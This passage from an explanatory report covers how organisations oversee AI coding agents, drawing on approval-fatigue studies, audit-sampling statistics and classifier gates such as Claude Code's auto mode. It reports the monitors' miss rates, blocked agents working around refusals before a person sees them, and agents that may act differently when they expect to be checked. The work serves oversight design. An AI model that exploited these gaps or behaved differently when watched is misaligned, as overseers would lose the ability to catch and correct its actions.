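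One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply explains why agents are harder to oversee, but does not show that people get worse at overseeing them. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues allows a weak test of whether they do, because some participants had used agents much more than others. Those with more experience were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, but with 36 people and no measurements over time, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual loss of skill.

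### When more approvals make things less safe

If each request tires the reviewer, asking for more approvals could increase the number of dangerous actions that get through. Turan (2026) simulates this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, the share of actions the person has to review.

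The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, each further request makes her less reliable:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests she has received so far, and r(ℓ) is her detection rate for dangerous actions at that point. If her capacity is 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Her detection rate then falls to 70% at the 40th request, 30% at the 60th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

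Suppose a dangerous command is the 60th request of the day. If the program had let 20 harmless actions through without review, the command would have been the 40th request, and the reviewer's chance of stopping it would have been 70% instead of 30%. But the program also lets some dangerous actions through by mistake. The best threshold balances these mistakes against the reviewer's fatigue.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions. Of these, 83 were dangerous, meaning they should have required approval or been blocked. The table shows the results for three levels of capacity.

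| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing between 64% and 72% of the actions. Increasing the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 made a larger difference than choosing the best threshold.

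However, Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. The simulation had no human reviewers, and the result follows from the formula, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, never recovers and tires at the same rate whether she spends two seconds or two minutes on a request. If her performance declined more slowly, the best escalation rate would be closer to 100%. The actions are also unusual because Turan chose many of them to be difficult, and no one else labelled them. An organisation should not adopt 64% or 72% as a target.

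Turan also reports results from a language model playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The three agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). Their disagreement shows that the model's answers depend on the character it plays, but it doesn't measure how much real reviewers would disagree.

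The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the requests. If she reviewed the requests with the highest risk scores first, additional low-scoring requests would come last and could not affect her earlier decisions. In Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so in this order the extra requests could only help. Sorting is possible for actions that can wait until the end of the day, but not when an agent needs an answer to each request before it can continue.

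Better evidence supports a related reason to ask for approval less often. If 20 of the 1,000 requests a reviewer sees are faulty, a program that removed 800 harmless requests and no faulty ones would raise the faulty share from 2% to 10%. The low-prevalence effect suggests that she would then notice more of the faulty actions, even if she never got tired. Psychologists have measured this effect many times, but not yet in people who approve agents' commands.

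The shop can test whether its own reviewers tire by placing similar seeded errors at random points in the day and comparing the detection rate for the first 25 requests with the rate after the 60th. With 40 seeded errors in each group, a fall from 70% to 50% could be due to chance, but with 100 in each it probably would not be. If detection falls, the shop can limit requests per reviewer or add breaks, then repeat the test to see whether detection improves.

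## How many actions to sample: methods from financial auditing

On Fridays, a colleague at the online shop audits 20 of the 900 actions the agents took that week. If she finds nothing wrong, she has learned little, because even if 10% of the actions were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no faulty ones about one time in eight.

Financial auditors face the same problem when they check a company's accounts. A large company records millions of transactions a year, and its auditors may examine a few hundred. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use versions of an international standard, such as *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), and *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the Irish regulator, IAASA. Under all these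 standards, every item must have a chance of being selected if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the items she did not examine.

### Attribute sampling

Auditors use attribute sampling to estimate how often items fail a yes-or-no test. The test is usually whether staff followed a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. A payment without that approval is called a deviation.

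Before choosing payments to test, the auditor sets a tolerable deviation rate, the highest failure rate at which she would still rely on the control as planned. According to the PCAOB, 5% or less may be reasonable if she plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more if she plans to rely on it less. She estimates the actual rate from earlier audits or a few payments. She also chooses a confidence level, usually 90% or 95%, to limit the risk of accepting a control that fails more often than she can tolerate.

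These tolerable rates are too high for most agents. A payment without a recorded approval is often still proper, so a 5% deviation rate normally means that far fewer than 5% of payments are wrong. But every faulty action is a mistake, so an agent with a 5% error rate makes 50,000 mistakes in a million actions. An organisation has to set its own tolerable rate based on the harm a faulty action could do.

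The sample size follows from a short calculation. If p is the share of actions that are faulty and d is the reviewer's detection rate, each randomly chosen action has a probability pd of leading to a catch. The probability that n actions in a row lead to no catch is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd)

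For a perfect reviewer (d = 1) and an error rate of 5%, n is 58.4, rounded up to 59. If 5% or more of the actions were faulty, a sample of 59 would contain at least one faulty action at least 95% of the time. A reviewer who finds none can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. The table also gives the sample sizes needed to support the same conclusion when the reviewer finds one or two faulty actions.

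| Conclusion at 95% confidence | No faults found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

When the reviewer finds no faults, dividing three by the tolerable error rate gives almost the same sample size. If the Friday audit of 20 actions finds no faults, it can support only the claim that the error rate is below about 14%.

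Auditors use similar sample sizes. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six large accounting firms and found that samples for testing controls ranged from 22 to 59 items. The formula gives 22 items for a tolerable rate of 10% at 90% confidence, and 59 items for a tolerable rate of 5% at 95% confidence.

The confidence level is the chance that a sample would have exposed a bad error rate, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the rate is acceptable. In the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which examined the methods of seven large UK firms, a 95% confidence level means to an auditor that the balance tested has a 95% probability of being free of serious error. The formula does not support that reading, because the probability also depends on what was known beforehand. If an agent has made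 mistakes in 3% of its actions every month for a year, one faultless sample of 299 is more likely to result from an inattentive reviewer or a lucky draw than it would be if the agent had always been reliable.

Christensen and colleagues found that audit teams typically plan for no faults, which keeps the sample small. However, good agents often fail such a test. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, but a sample of 299 of its actions has a 26% chance of containing at least one fault. If the organisation reviews 628 actions and allows two faults, the same agent fails less than 3% of the time. Two of the firms that the FRC studied let their teams plan for one deviation, which raises the sample from 25 items to 40. At 90% confidence, both samples support a deviation rate below about 9%, so the extra 15 items allow for one deviation without making the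 test stricter.

A larger sample is pointless if the error rate is obviously too high. When IAASA's auditors expect an unacceptably high deviation rate, they normally skip the test and look for other evidence. If 10 of the first 50 actions are faulty and the limit is 1%, the organisation should stop sampling and repair the agent.

### The number and the percentage

The formula does not include the total number of actions, which has a "negligible effect" on sample size in large populations, according to IAASA, and "virtually no effect" according to the PCAOB. If 1% of actions are faulty, a randomly chosen action has a 1% chance of being faulty whether there are ten thousand actions or a million. In a small population the sample can be slightly smaller, because the reviewed actions make up a noticeable share of the total. The next table gives the sample size needed to support an error rate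 below 1%, at 95% confidence, when a perfect reviewer finds no faults.

| Actions in the period | Sample needed | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 254 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

A lower sampling rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean weaker evidence about the error rate. If a company's agents go from 10,000 actions a month to a million and its staff still review about 300 a month, the sampling rate falls from 3% to 0.03%, but the company knows the error rate as precisely as before. A company that reviews 5% of 400 actions knows far less about its error rate than one that reviews 0.1% of a million, because it has reviewed only 20 actions rather than 1,000.

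However, the same error rate does more damage at higher volume. A 1% error rate means 100 faulty actions in 10,000, but 10,000 in a million. A company that can tolerate only 100 faulty actions a month has to rule out an error rate of 0.01% once it reaches a million actions a month. That takes a sample of about 29,500 actions, or 3%, the same percentage it needed at 10,000 actions. So a company needs to sample a fixed percentage of its actions if it limits the number of faulty ones, but not if it limits the error rate.

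The chance of catching one rare disastrous action depends on the percentage of actions reviewed. That percentage, shown in the last column of the table, is also the chance that the sample includes any particular action. If one of a million actions wipes a customer database, 299 random reviews have a 0.03% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require 950,000 reviews. A reviewer who detects 70% of such actions could not reach a 95% chance of catching it even by reviewing all million.

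Auditors deal with this by checking all of certain items and sampling only from the rest. Under the PCAOB's standard, they examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues require or encourage this for items above the tolerable error. The shop could likewise review every command that can erase customers' records, then estimate the error rate of the remaining actions from a random sample.

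### When the sample contains faults

Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept that the deviation rate is below 5%. Two or more deviations may be too many to accept this, and the auditor must judge whether one is. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation 19% of the time and at most two 42% of the time. Finding one deviation supports a rate below 5% at only 81% confidence, and finding two supports it at only 58%.

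The auditor also has to find out why each deviation happened. If several have something in common, such as a location or a type of transaction, IAASA suggests checking every item with that feature. Agents' logs make this easy. If the shop's colleague finds a deployment that used the option to rebuild the database, she can search for every other command that included it, which takes almost no time compared with reviewing another 300 actions at random. She should report any deviations she finds this way separately, because they did not come from the random sample.

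The FRC allows auditors to treat a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has made them highly certain that it does not represent the rest of the population. Firms apply this rule differently. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it never allows the exception, while another could say only that its teams set errors aside in less than half of the tests that use sampling. For an agent, correcting the instruction that caused a fault does not make the fault an anomaly, because the agent had that instruction for the whole period and the sample still describes what it did.

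Some firms respond to a deviation by doubling the sample, and accept the control if they find no more. This can add only a little risk of accepting a bad control. Suppose an auditor accepts a control if the first 59 items contain no deviations, or if they contain one and the next 59 contain none. If the true deviation rate is 5%, she will wrongly accept the control 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% without the second sample. The risk would grow if she kept extending the sample until it passed, so she should fix the rule in advance. One expert in the survey said their firm rarely extends samples because auditors would probably find more deviations. Its auditors do more checks on the transactions themselves instead.

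To estimate how much money is misstated, auditors have to project the errors in their sample to the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatements, and projects a total of $60,000. Audit teams sometimes skip this step because the error in the sample looks small, according to an expert quoted by Christensen and colleagues. An organisation that reviews agents can easily make the same mistake. If 300 actions sampled from a million include one mistaken refund of $40, the best estimate is about 3,300 such refunds, worth $133,000. The 95% upper limit is about 15,700 refunds.

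If an auditor cannot check an item because its documents are lost, and no alternative test is suitable, the FRC requires her to treat it as a deviation from the control. A sampled action with an incomplete log should likewise count as faulty. Otherwise, an agent that kept incomplete records of its worst actions would get better results. Sampling from the log also cannot reveal actions that were never logged. The PCAOB gives the example of unrecorded debts, which an auditor can find by starting from later payments instead of the list of debts. Similarly, the shop could check that every refund in its payment provider's records appears in the agents' log.

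### Reviewers' mistakes

In auditing, sampling risk is the risk that a sample differs from the population. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can lead to a wrong conclusion, such as examining a false invoice without noticing that it is false. A larger sample reduces sampling risk, but nonsampling risk remains even if the auditor examines every item.

The formula can account for part of this risk through the detection rate. If reviewers catch 70% of the faulty actions they examine, they will find faults in only 0.7% of reviews when the error rate is 1%, and the sample needed to support a rate below 1% rises from 299 to 427. The shop's test with 40 seeded errors gave a detection rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be 55%, which would require a sample of 544. The Friday auditor has more time than the people who approve requests and knows what happened afterwards, so she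 may well catch more faults, and the shop should measure her detection rate separately. If she cannot recognise a certain kind of fault at all, a larger sample will not reveal it.

The PCAOB's standard in force until 15 December 2026 states, more optimistically, that planning, supervision and good practice can make nonsampling risk negligible, and its numerical model assumes that it is. Radiologists and programmers missed too many seeded errors for an organisation to assume that this risk is negligible when people review agents' actions.

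### Sampling in practice

The FRC found no significant deficiencies in the seven firms' written methodologies, but its reviews of actual audits found several. Some teams recorded that they had chosen items at random when they had picked them haphazardly, meaning by hand and without a system. A person who picks this way may avoid items that look tedious, so the error rate in the sample may differ from the rate in the population. Some firms also struggled at first to explain how their sample sizes followed from the statistics, because they had adopted the original models so long ago.

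The more serious problem was that teams overestimated their other evidence and so took samples that were too small. An auditor who has already tested a company's controls may examine fewer transactions, just as a company might review fewer of its AI agents' actions because an automated monitor checks them all. How much smaller her sample can be depends on how she combines the two sources of evidence. Firms generally add the confidence from each. In the FRC's example, 60% from controls and 30% from a sample add up to the required 90%. The PCAOB's model instead multiplies the risks of missing an error. If the controls would miss it 40% of the time and the sample 70%, both would miss it 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), which leaves 72% confidence.

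To reach 90% confidence by multiplication, the sample has to provide 75% confidence. For a tolerable error rate of 5%, that requires 28 items, while 30% confidence requires only seven. Even multiplication overstates the combined confidence if the two checks tend to miss the same errors. A reviewer who trusts the monitor's verdict adds little to the monitor's check, however many actions she reads.

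Other samples do not represent all the items the auditors are testing. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes audit teams whose samples could not be expected to represent the revenue from each product, each group of investments or all of a bank's commercial loans. A company that runs one agent to write code and another to answer customers could make the same mistake by sampling from their combined log. If the coding agent takes 95% of the actions, a sample of 299 will contain about 15 from the other agent. If reviewers find no errors in those 15, the company can conclude only that the second agent's error rate is probably below 18%.

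A sample can show that a failure rate has fallen, but not why. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four firms' audits in 2025, down from 20% in 2024, and in 23% of audits across all firms, down from 38%. These deficiencies cover every part of an audit, not only sampling. According to a calculation on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), based on 64 inspected audits per firm, chance would produce the Big Four's improvement about once in 14,000 times. But the improvement could come from better audits, a change in how inspectors work or a more lenient regulator. A fall in the number of faulty AI actions that a company finds in its monthly sample could have the same kinds of explanation.

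The calculation also treats the inspected audits as a random sample. The PCAOB selects some at random and others because they seem risky. In 2024 its staff expected to report serious deficiencies in about 19% of the random selections and 37% of the risk-based ones, so a combined rate does not describe audits in general. Only the 19% can be projected to the pool of audits from which the random selections were drawn. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says a deficiency usually means the auditor gathered too little evidence, and rarely that the accounts were wrong.

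### Monetary-unit sampling

Attribute sampling gives a $40 refund the same chance of selection as a $2,500 one. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars and examines the items that contain them, so larger items are more likely to be selected. Monetary-unit sampling was the most common statistical method for checking amounts at the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed.

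For example, an auditor has five refunds worth $4,000 in total and wants to select four dollars. She divides $4,000 by four to get an interval of $1,000, picks a random dollar from the first 1,000, say the 700th, and then takes every thousandth dollar after it.

| Refund | Dollars it contains | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1 to 40 | 4% |
| $900 | 41 to 940 | 90% |
| $60 | 941 to 1,000 | 6% |
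| $2,500 | 1,001 to 3,500 | 100% |
| $500 | 3,501 to 4,000 | 50% |

The 700th dollar is in the $900 refund, the 1,700th and 2,700th are in the $2,500 refund, and the 3,700th is in the $500 refund. The auditor examines those three refunds. This method always selects any item at least as large as the interval.

The conclusion is about the share of money that is wrong rather than the share of items. If each refund is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 299 randomly chosen dollars with no errors support the claim that less than 1% of the money is wrong. The FRC asked how many items each firm's software would select from a balance of £31.5 million if the firm could tolerate £1.2 million of error and had no other evidence. The answers ranged from 71 to 79. For that tolerable error, which is 3.8% of the balance, the formula gives 78 items at 95% confidence.

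An organisation can sample agents' actions in the same way by giving each action a weight for the harm it could do. If 160 of 20,000 actions are irreversible and have a weight of 100 each, and every other action has a weight of one, the total weight is 35,840. A sample of 200 units has an interval of 179, so each irreversible action has a 56% chance of selection and each other action about 0.6%. On average, the sample will contain 89 irreversible actions and 111 others, while a simple random sample of the same size would contain only one or two irreversible actions.

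Suppose the reviewers find three faulty actions in this sample, two irreversible and one reversible. Three of 200 is 1.5%, which estimates faulty actions' share of the total weight. To estimate the share of actions that are faulty, the reviewers have to count each fault as the number of actions it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. The two irreversible faults represent 1.8 actions each and the reversible one represents 179, so the estimate is about 183 faulty actions, or 0.9%. Nearly all of that comes from the one reversible fault, so the estimate is very imprecise. A company that mainly wants the overall error rate should use a simple random sample.

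Auditors can weight each item by its recorded dollar amount, but the harm an AI action could do has to be guessed. The method also works poorly when the recorded amount is too low, since a $10,000 debt entered as $10 has almost no chance of being selected. Likewise, an action that software wrongly labels harmless is unlikely to be selected. Setting a minimum weight gives every action some chance of selection, but it doesn't make a mislabelled action likely to be selected.

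A simpler option is stratification, dividing the actions into groups and sampling each group separately. The organisation might review all 160 irreversible actions and 299 of the others. Each group's results apply only to that group, but nobody has to choose a weight.

### Whether the assumptions hold for agents

The formula assumes that the reviewer draws each action at random from the whole log. Faults tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands its task may take twenty faulty actions in a row. The formula still holds if the reviewer draws the actions one by one, but not if she reviews whole sessions to avoid reading a new history for every action. IAASA warns auditors against selecting blocks of neighbouring items because they tend to resemble one another.

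Statisticians correct for clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of actions reviewed per session, and ρ measures how strongly faults cluster within sessions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (every session is either all faulty or all sound). If a reviewer examines ten actions in each of 30 sessions and ρ is 0.2, her 300 actions provide as much information as about 107 independent ones. Finding no faults then supports an error rate below 2.8%, rather than the 1% limit for 300 independent actions. If ρ is 1, the 300 actions are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

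Reviewing whole sessions can still be a better use of time. If reading a session's history takes 90 seconds and reviewing each action takes 20, the 30 sessions take about two hours and 25 minutes, while 300 actions from 300 different sessions take more than nine hours. When ρ is 0.2, the reviewer gets the equivalent of 44 independent actions an hour from whole sessions and 33 from actions in separate sessions. When ρ is 0.5, she gets only 23 from whole sessions. An organisation can estimate ρ from the faults it has already found.

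Taking every fiftieth action is usually as good as a random draw, but IAASA cautions that the interval must not match a pattern in the population. Agents that repeat a routine produce such patterns. If the shop's agent always takes eighteen actions and deploys last, a reviewer who looks at every eighteenth action will see either only deployments or none. Software can select actions at random just as easily, so there is little reason to risk using a fixed interval.

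A sample is evidence only about the version of the agent that produced it. Christensen and colleagues found that auditors use sampling less for automated controls than for manual ones, presumably because ordinary software does the same thing every time. An agent can respond differently to the same request, and its behaviour can change when the company switches to a new model, rewrites its instructions or gives it another tool. If a company spreads 299 reviews evenly over a 30-day month and changes the model after day 20, only about 100 of the reviews concern the new model. If reviewers find no faults all month, the month as a whole passes the 1% test, but the reviews of the new model only support an error rate below 3%.

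Auditors have a similar problem when they test a control partway through the year. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found teams that had done this and then made no checks, not even inquiries, for the remaining months. A company that updates its agents every few weeks should start a new count with each update. It should use the old results to estimate the new version's error rate, not as evidence that the new version meets that rate. An agent may also act differently when it expects someone to check its work, so reviewers should choose the sample after the agent has acted, in a way it can't predict.

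## Sending reviewers the riskier actions

Reviewing a random sample of actions shows how often agents make mistakes but catches few of them. To catch more, an organisation can have software pick out the actions that look risky and send people only those. For agents, another AI model usually picks the actions, and in several coding products it now also decides whether to allow them.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

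In auto mode, most of Claude Code's actions never go to a person for review. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching a file, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow run immediately, though auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

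In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers that the action should be blocked, it considers the same action again in a second stage, this time reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but increased the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

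The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had asked for, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

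When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is at the keyboard, the program stops instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer miss rate, from Apollo Research's tests of the classifier with synthetic attacks. The rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% does not replace the earlier 17%. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan.

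### Auto-review in Cursor and Codex

The code editor Cursor has a similar feature. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on an allowlist run immediately and others run in a sandbox where possible. The rest go to a classifier, which can allow the action, tell the agent to try something else or ask the user.

Cursor's classifier can also open files before it decides. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the example of a command that runs a script, which may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. They report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions it missed, so the 4% shows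 only how often it intervenes.

OpenAI's version, for its coding agent Codex, leaves even fewer decisions to people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox and 720 went to an AI reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Under manual approval, it would have asked the user 720 times.

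In all three products, a block usually goes back to the agent before any person sees it. This saves time, but a developer who receives finished work may never learn that the agent first tried to delete a database. An organisation that uses such a filter should log the blocks and have someone read a sample.

### What a filter does to the measures

Suppose the online shop instead uses a filter with Anthropic's error rates and sends every flagged action to a person. Its agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty. The filter flags 83 of the faulty actions and about 400 of the 99,900 good ones, 483 in total. The reviewers have 12 hours between them.

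| | Reviewing everything | Reviewing flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 100,000 | 483 |
| Coverage | 100% | 0.48% |
| Mean depth | 0.43 s | 89 s |
| Attention per action | 0.43 s | 0.43 s |
| Faulty actions among those reviewed | 100 (0.1%) | 83 (17%) |
| Approval rate of a perfect reviewer | 99.9% | 83% |

Attention per action is the same in both columns. Coverage falls almost to zero, but the reviewers now have enough time to find problems in the actions they review. The approval rate should also drop sharply when the shop introduces the filter, even if the reviewers are no stricter than before.

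If the reviewers detect 70% of the faulty actions they see, they catch 58 of the 100 (0.83 × 0.7). If they had spent the same 89 seconds on each of 483 random actions, they would have caught about one faulty action in every three such batches. Seeing a higher share of faulty actions may also make them more alert. But reviewers spend no time on the 17 faulty actions that the filter missed, however long they spend on the flagged ones.

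These results depend on how common faults are. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were faulty, rather than 100, the filter would still flag about 400 good actions, and only 2% of the queue would be faulty. The calculation also assumes that the two error rates apply to the same agents, although they come from different sets of actions.

Some filters give a risk score instead of a yes or no, so the organisation can choose how much to flag. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each code change. In its example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, six times as many as a random 10% would. Flagging more changes would catch more of these but take more of the reviewers' time.

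Meta uses the score, together with an AI reviewer and other checks, to accept some code changes without human review. By the time of the study, the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. However, Meta's rules allowed the system to review only changes that looked safe, so the comparison does not show that the system reviews code better than people do.

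### Finding what the filter missed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report two figures, precision and recall. For agents, these are:

precision = faulty actions flagged / all actions flagged

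recall = faulty actions flagged / all faulty actions

The shop's filter has a precision of 17% and a recall of 83%. Its accuracy, the share of actions it sorts correctly, is 99.6%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Wei and colleagues show the problem with a filter that removes comments containing certain keywords. On 1.7 million comments, its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only 33% of the toxic ones.

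Raising a filter's precision usually lowers its recall, and the right balance depends on what happens to the items it doesn't flag. For an AI tool that comments on code, OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall so that developers would not waste time on false alarms and stop trusting the tool. That choice is reasonable if a person reads the code anyway, but it is riskier for a filter that decides whether anyone reviews an action at all.

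Precision is easy to measure, because reviewers already check the flagged actions. To measure recall, reviewers also have to check actions that the filter did not flag. At the shop, 17 of the 99,517 unflagged actions are faulty. A random sample would have to include about 16,000 unflagged actions for a 95% chance of containing even one faulty one. At 89 seconds each, reviewing them would take almost 400 hours.

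Reviewing a sample of 300 actions takes less than eight hours, but finding no faults in it would show only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged actions are faulty. The filter could still have missed nearly 1,000 faults, for a recall of 8%. The smaller sample is useful mainly for detecting a rise in missed faults. If an update to the agent made 2% of the unflagged actions faulty, a random sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one faulty action. Reviewers could also find a kind of fault that the filter's designers had not thought of.

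Stratified sampling can reduce the labeling work. Wei and colleagues had a second classifier score the comments that the filter had left up and grouped them by score. People would label a few comments from each group, then spend the rest of their time on the groups where the labels were least predictable. Multiplying each group's rate of toxic comments by its size and adding the results gives an estimate for all the comments left up. In simulations, this took as few as half the labels that a simple random sample needed. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people label comments from every group and each group's rate comes from their labels.

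The shop could use the two stages of Anthropic's classifier to form groups. At the published error rates, the second stage would clear about 8,100 actions that the first had flagged, including ten of the 17 missed faults. A sample of about 2,100 from this group would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those faults. The shop would also need to sample the 91,400 actions that the first stage did not flag, which contain the other seven. Finding one fault in a sample of 2,000 of those would add 46 to the estimated number of missed faults, so the total would still be very uncertain.

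Testing the filter with seeded errors takes no reviewer time, but the result depends heavily on the choice of actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests that deliberately left unclear how much the agent was allowed to change, such as which branches to delete in a clean-up. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, according to *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, BestHub's summary of the paper. An AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking.

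BestHub's counts imply that 51 of the 142 dangerous actions never reached the classifier. The paper attributes many of the misses to file edits, which auto mode allows without a check if they are inside the project. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's 17% is a miss rate for agents in general. The shop's rate would depend on how often its staff give vague instructions and how much damage an agent can do by editing a file.

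### How much review a target requires

So far, the shop has started with 12 hours of review and asked what its reviewers could catch. It could instead decide how reliable the results must be and work out how much review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of audit, the agent has to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives an answer and a confidence level, and answers below a chosen level go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

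R = (1 − c) × a + c × h

where c is the share of cases that people review, a is the share of unreviewed answers that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer.

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find the confidence level at which each agent needed the least review. They aimed for 81% reliability, five points above their target of 76%, to leave a margin for error. They then tested that level on the other half. An agent passed only if the results showed, with 95% confidence, that its reliability was at least 76%.

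Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted whether it was right. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. An organisation that chose between the two on accuracy alone could have to review a third more cases.

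The two percentages are less precise than they look because both agents overshot the target, Sonnet 5 reaching 85.6% and GPT-5.4 reaching 82.8%. When an agent uses only a few confidence levels, the organisation may have to review far more cases than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it reached the target only when people reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents across a range of targets.

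A bigger limitation is that no clinician reviewed any of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still pass if accuracy on reviewed cases were as low as 67.7%, while GPT-5.4 would need at least 80.5%. If clinicians got only 70% right, Sonnet 5 would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail. Reviewers may well do worse than 90%, since the filter sends them the cases that were hardest for the agent. Such cases may also take longer, so an organisation deciding how many reviewers to hire has to measure review time as well as the share of cases reviewed.

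### Whether AI reviewers count as oversight

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that the people it replaces catch very little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Combining the two would have raised the total to only 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

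The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is some of the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through many prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

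The experiment probably makes the classifier look better than it would in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands that researchers swapped in may also have been unrelated to the task, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request would catch those easily. Anthropic, which is evaluating its own product, doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused.

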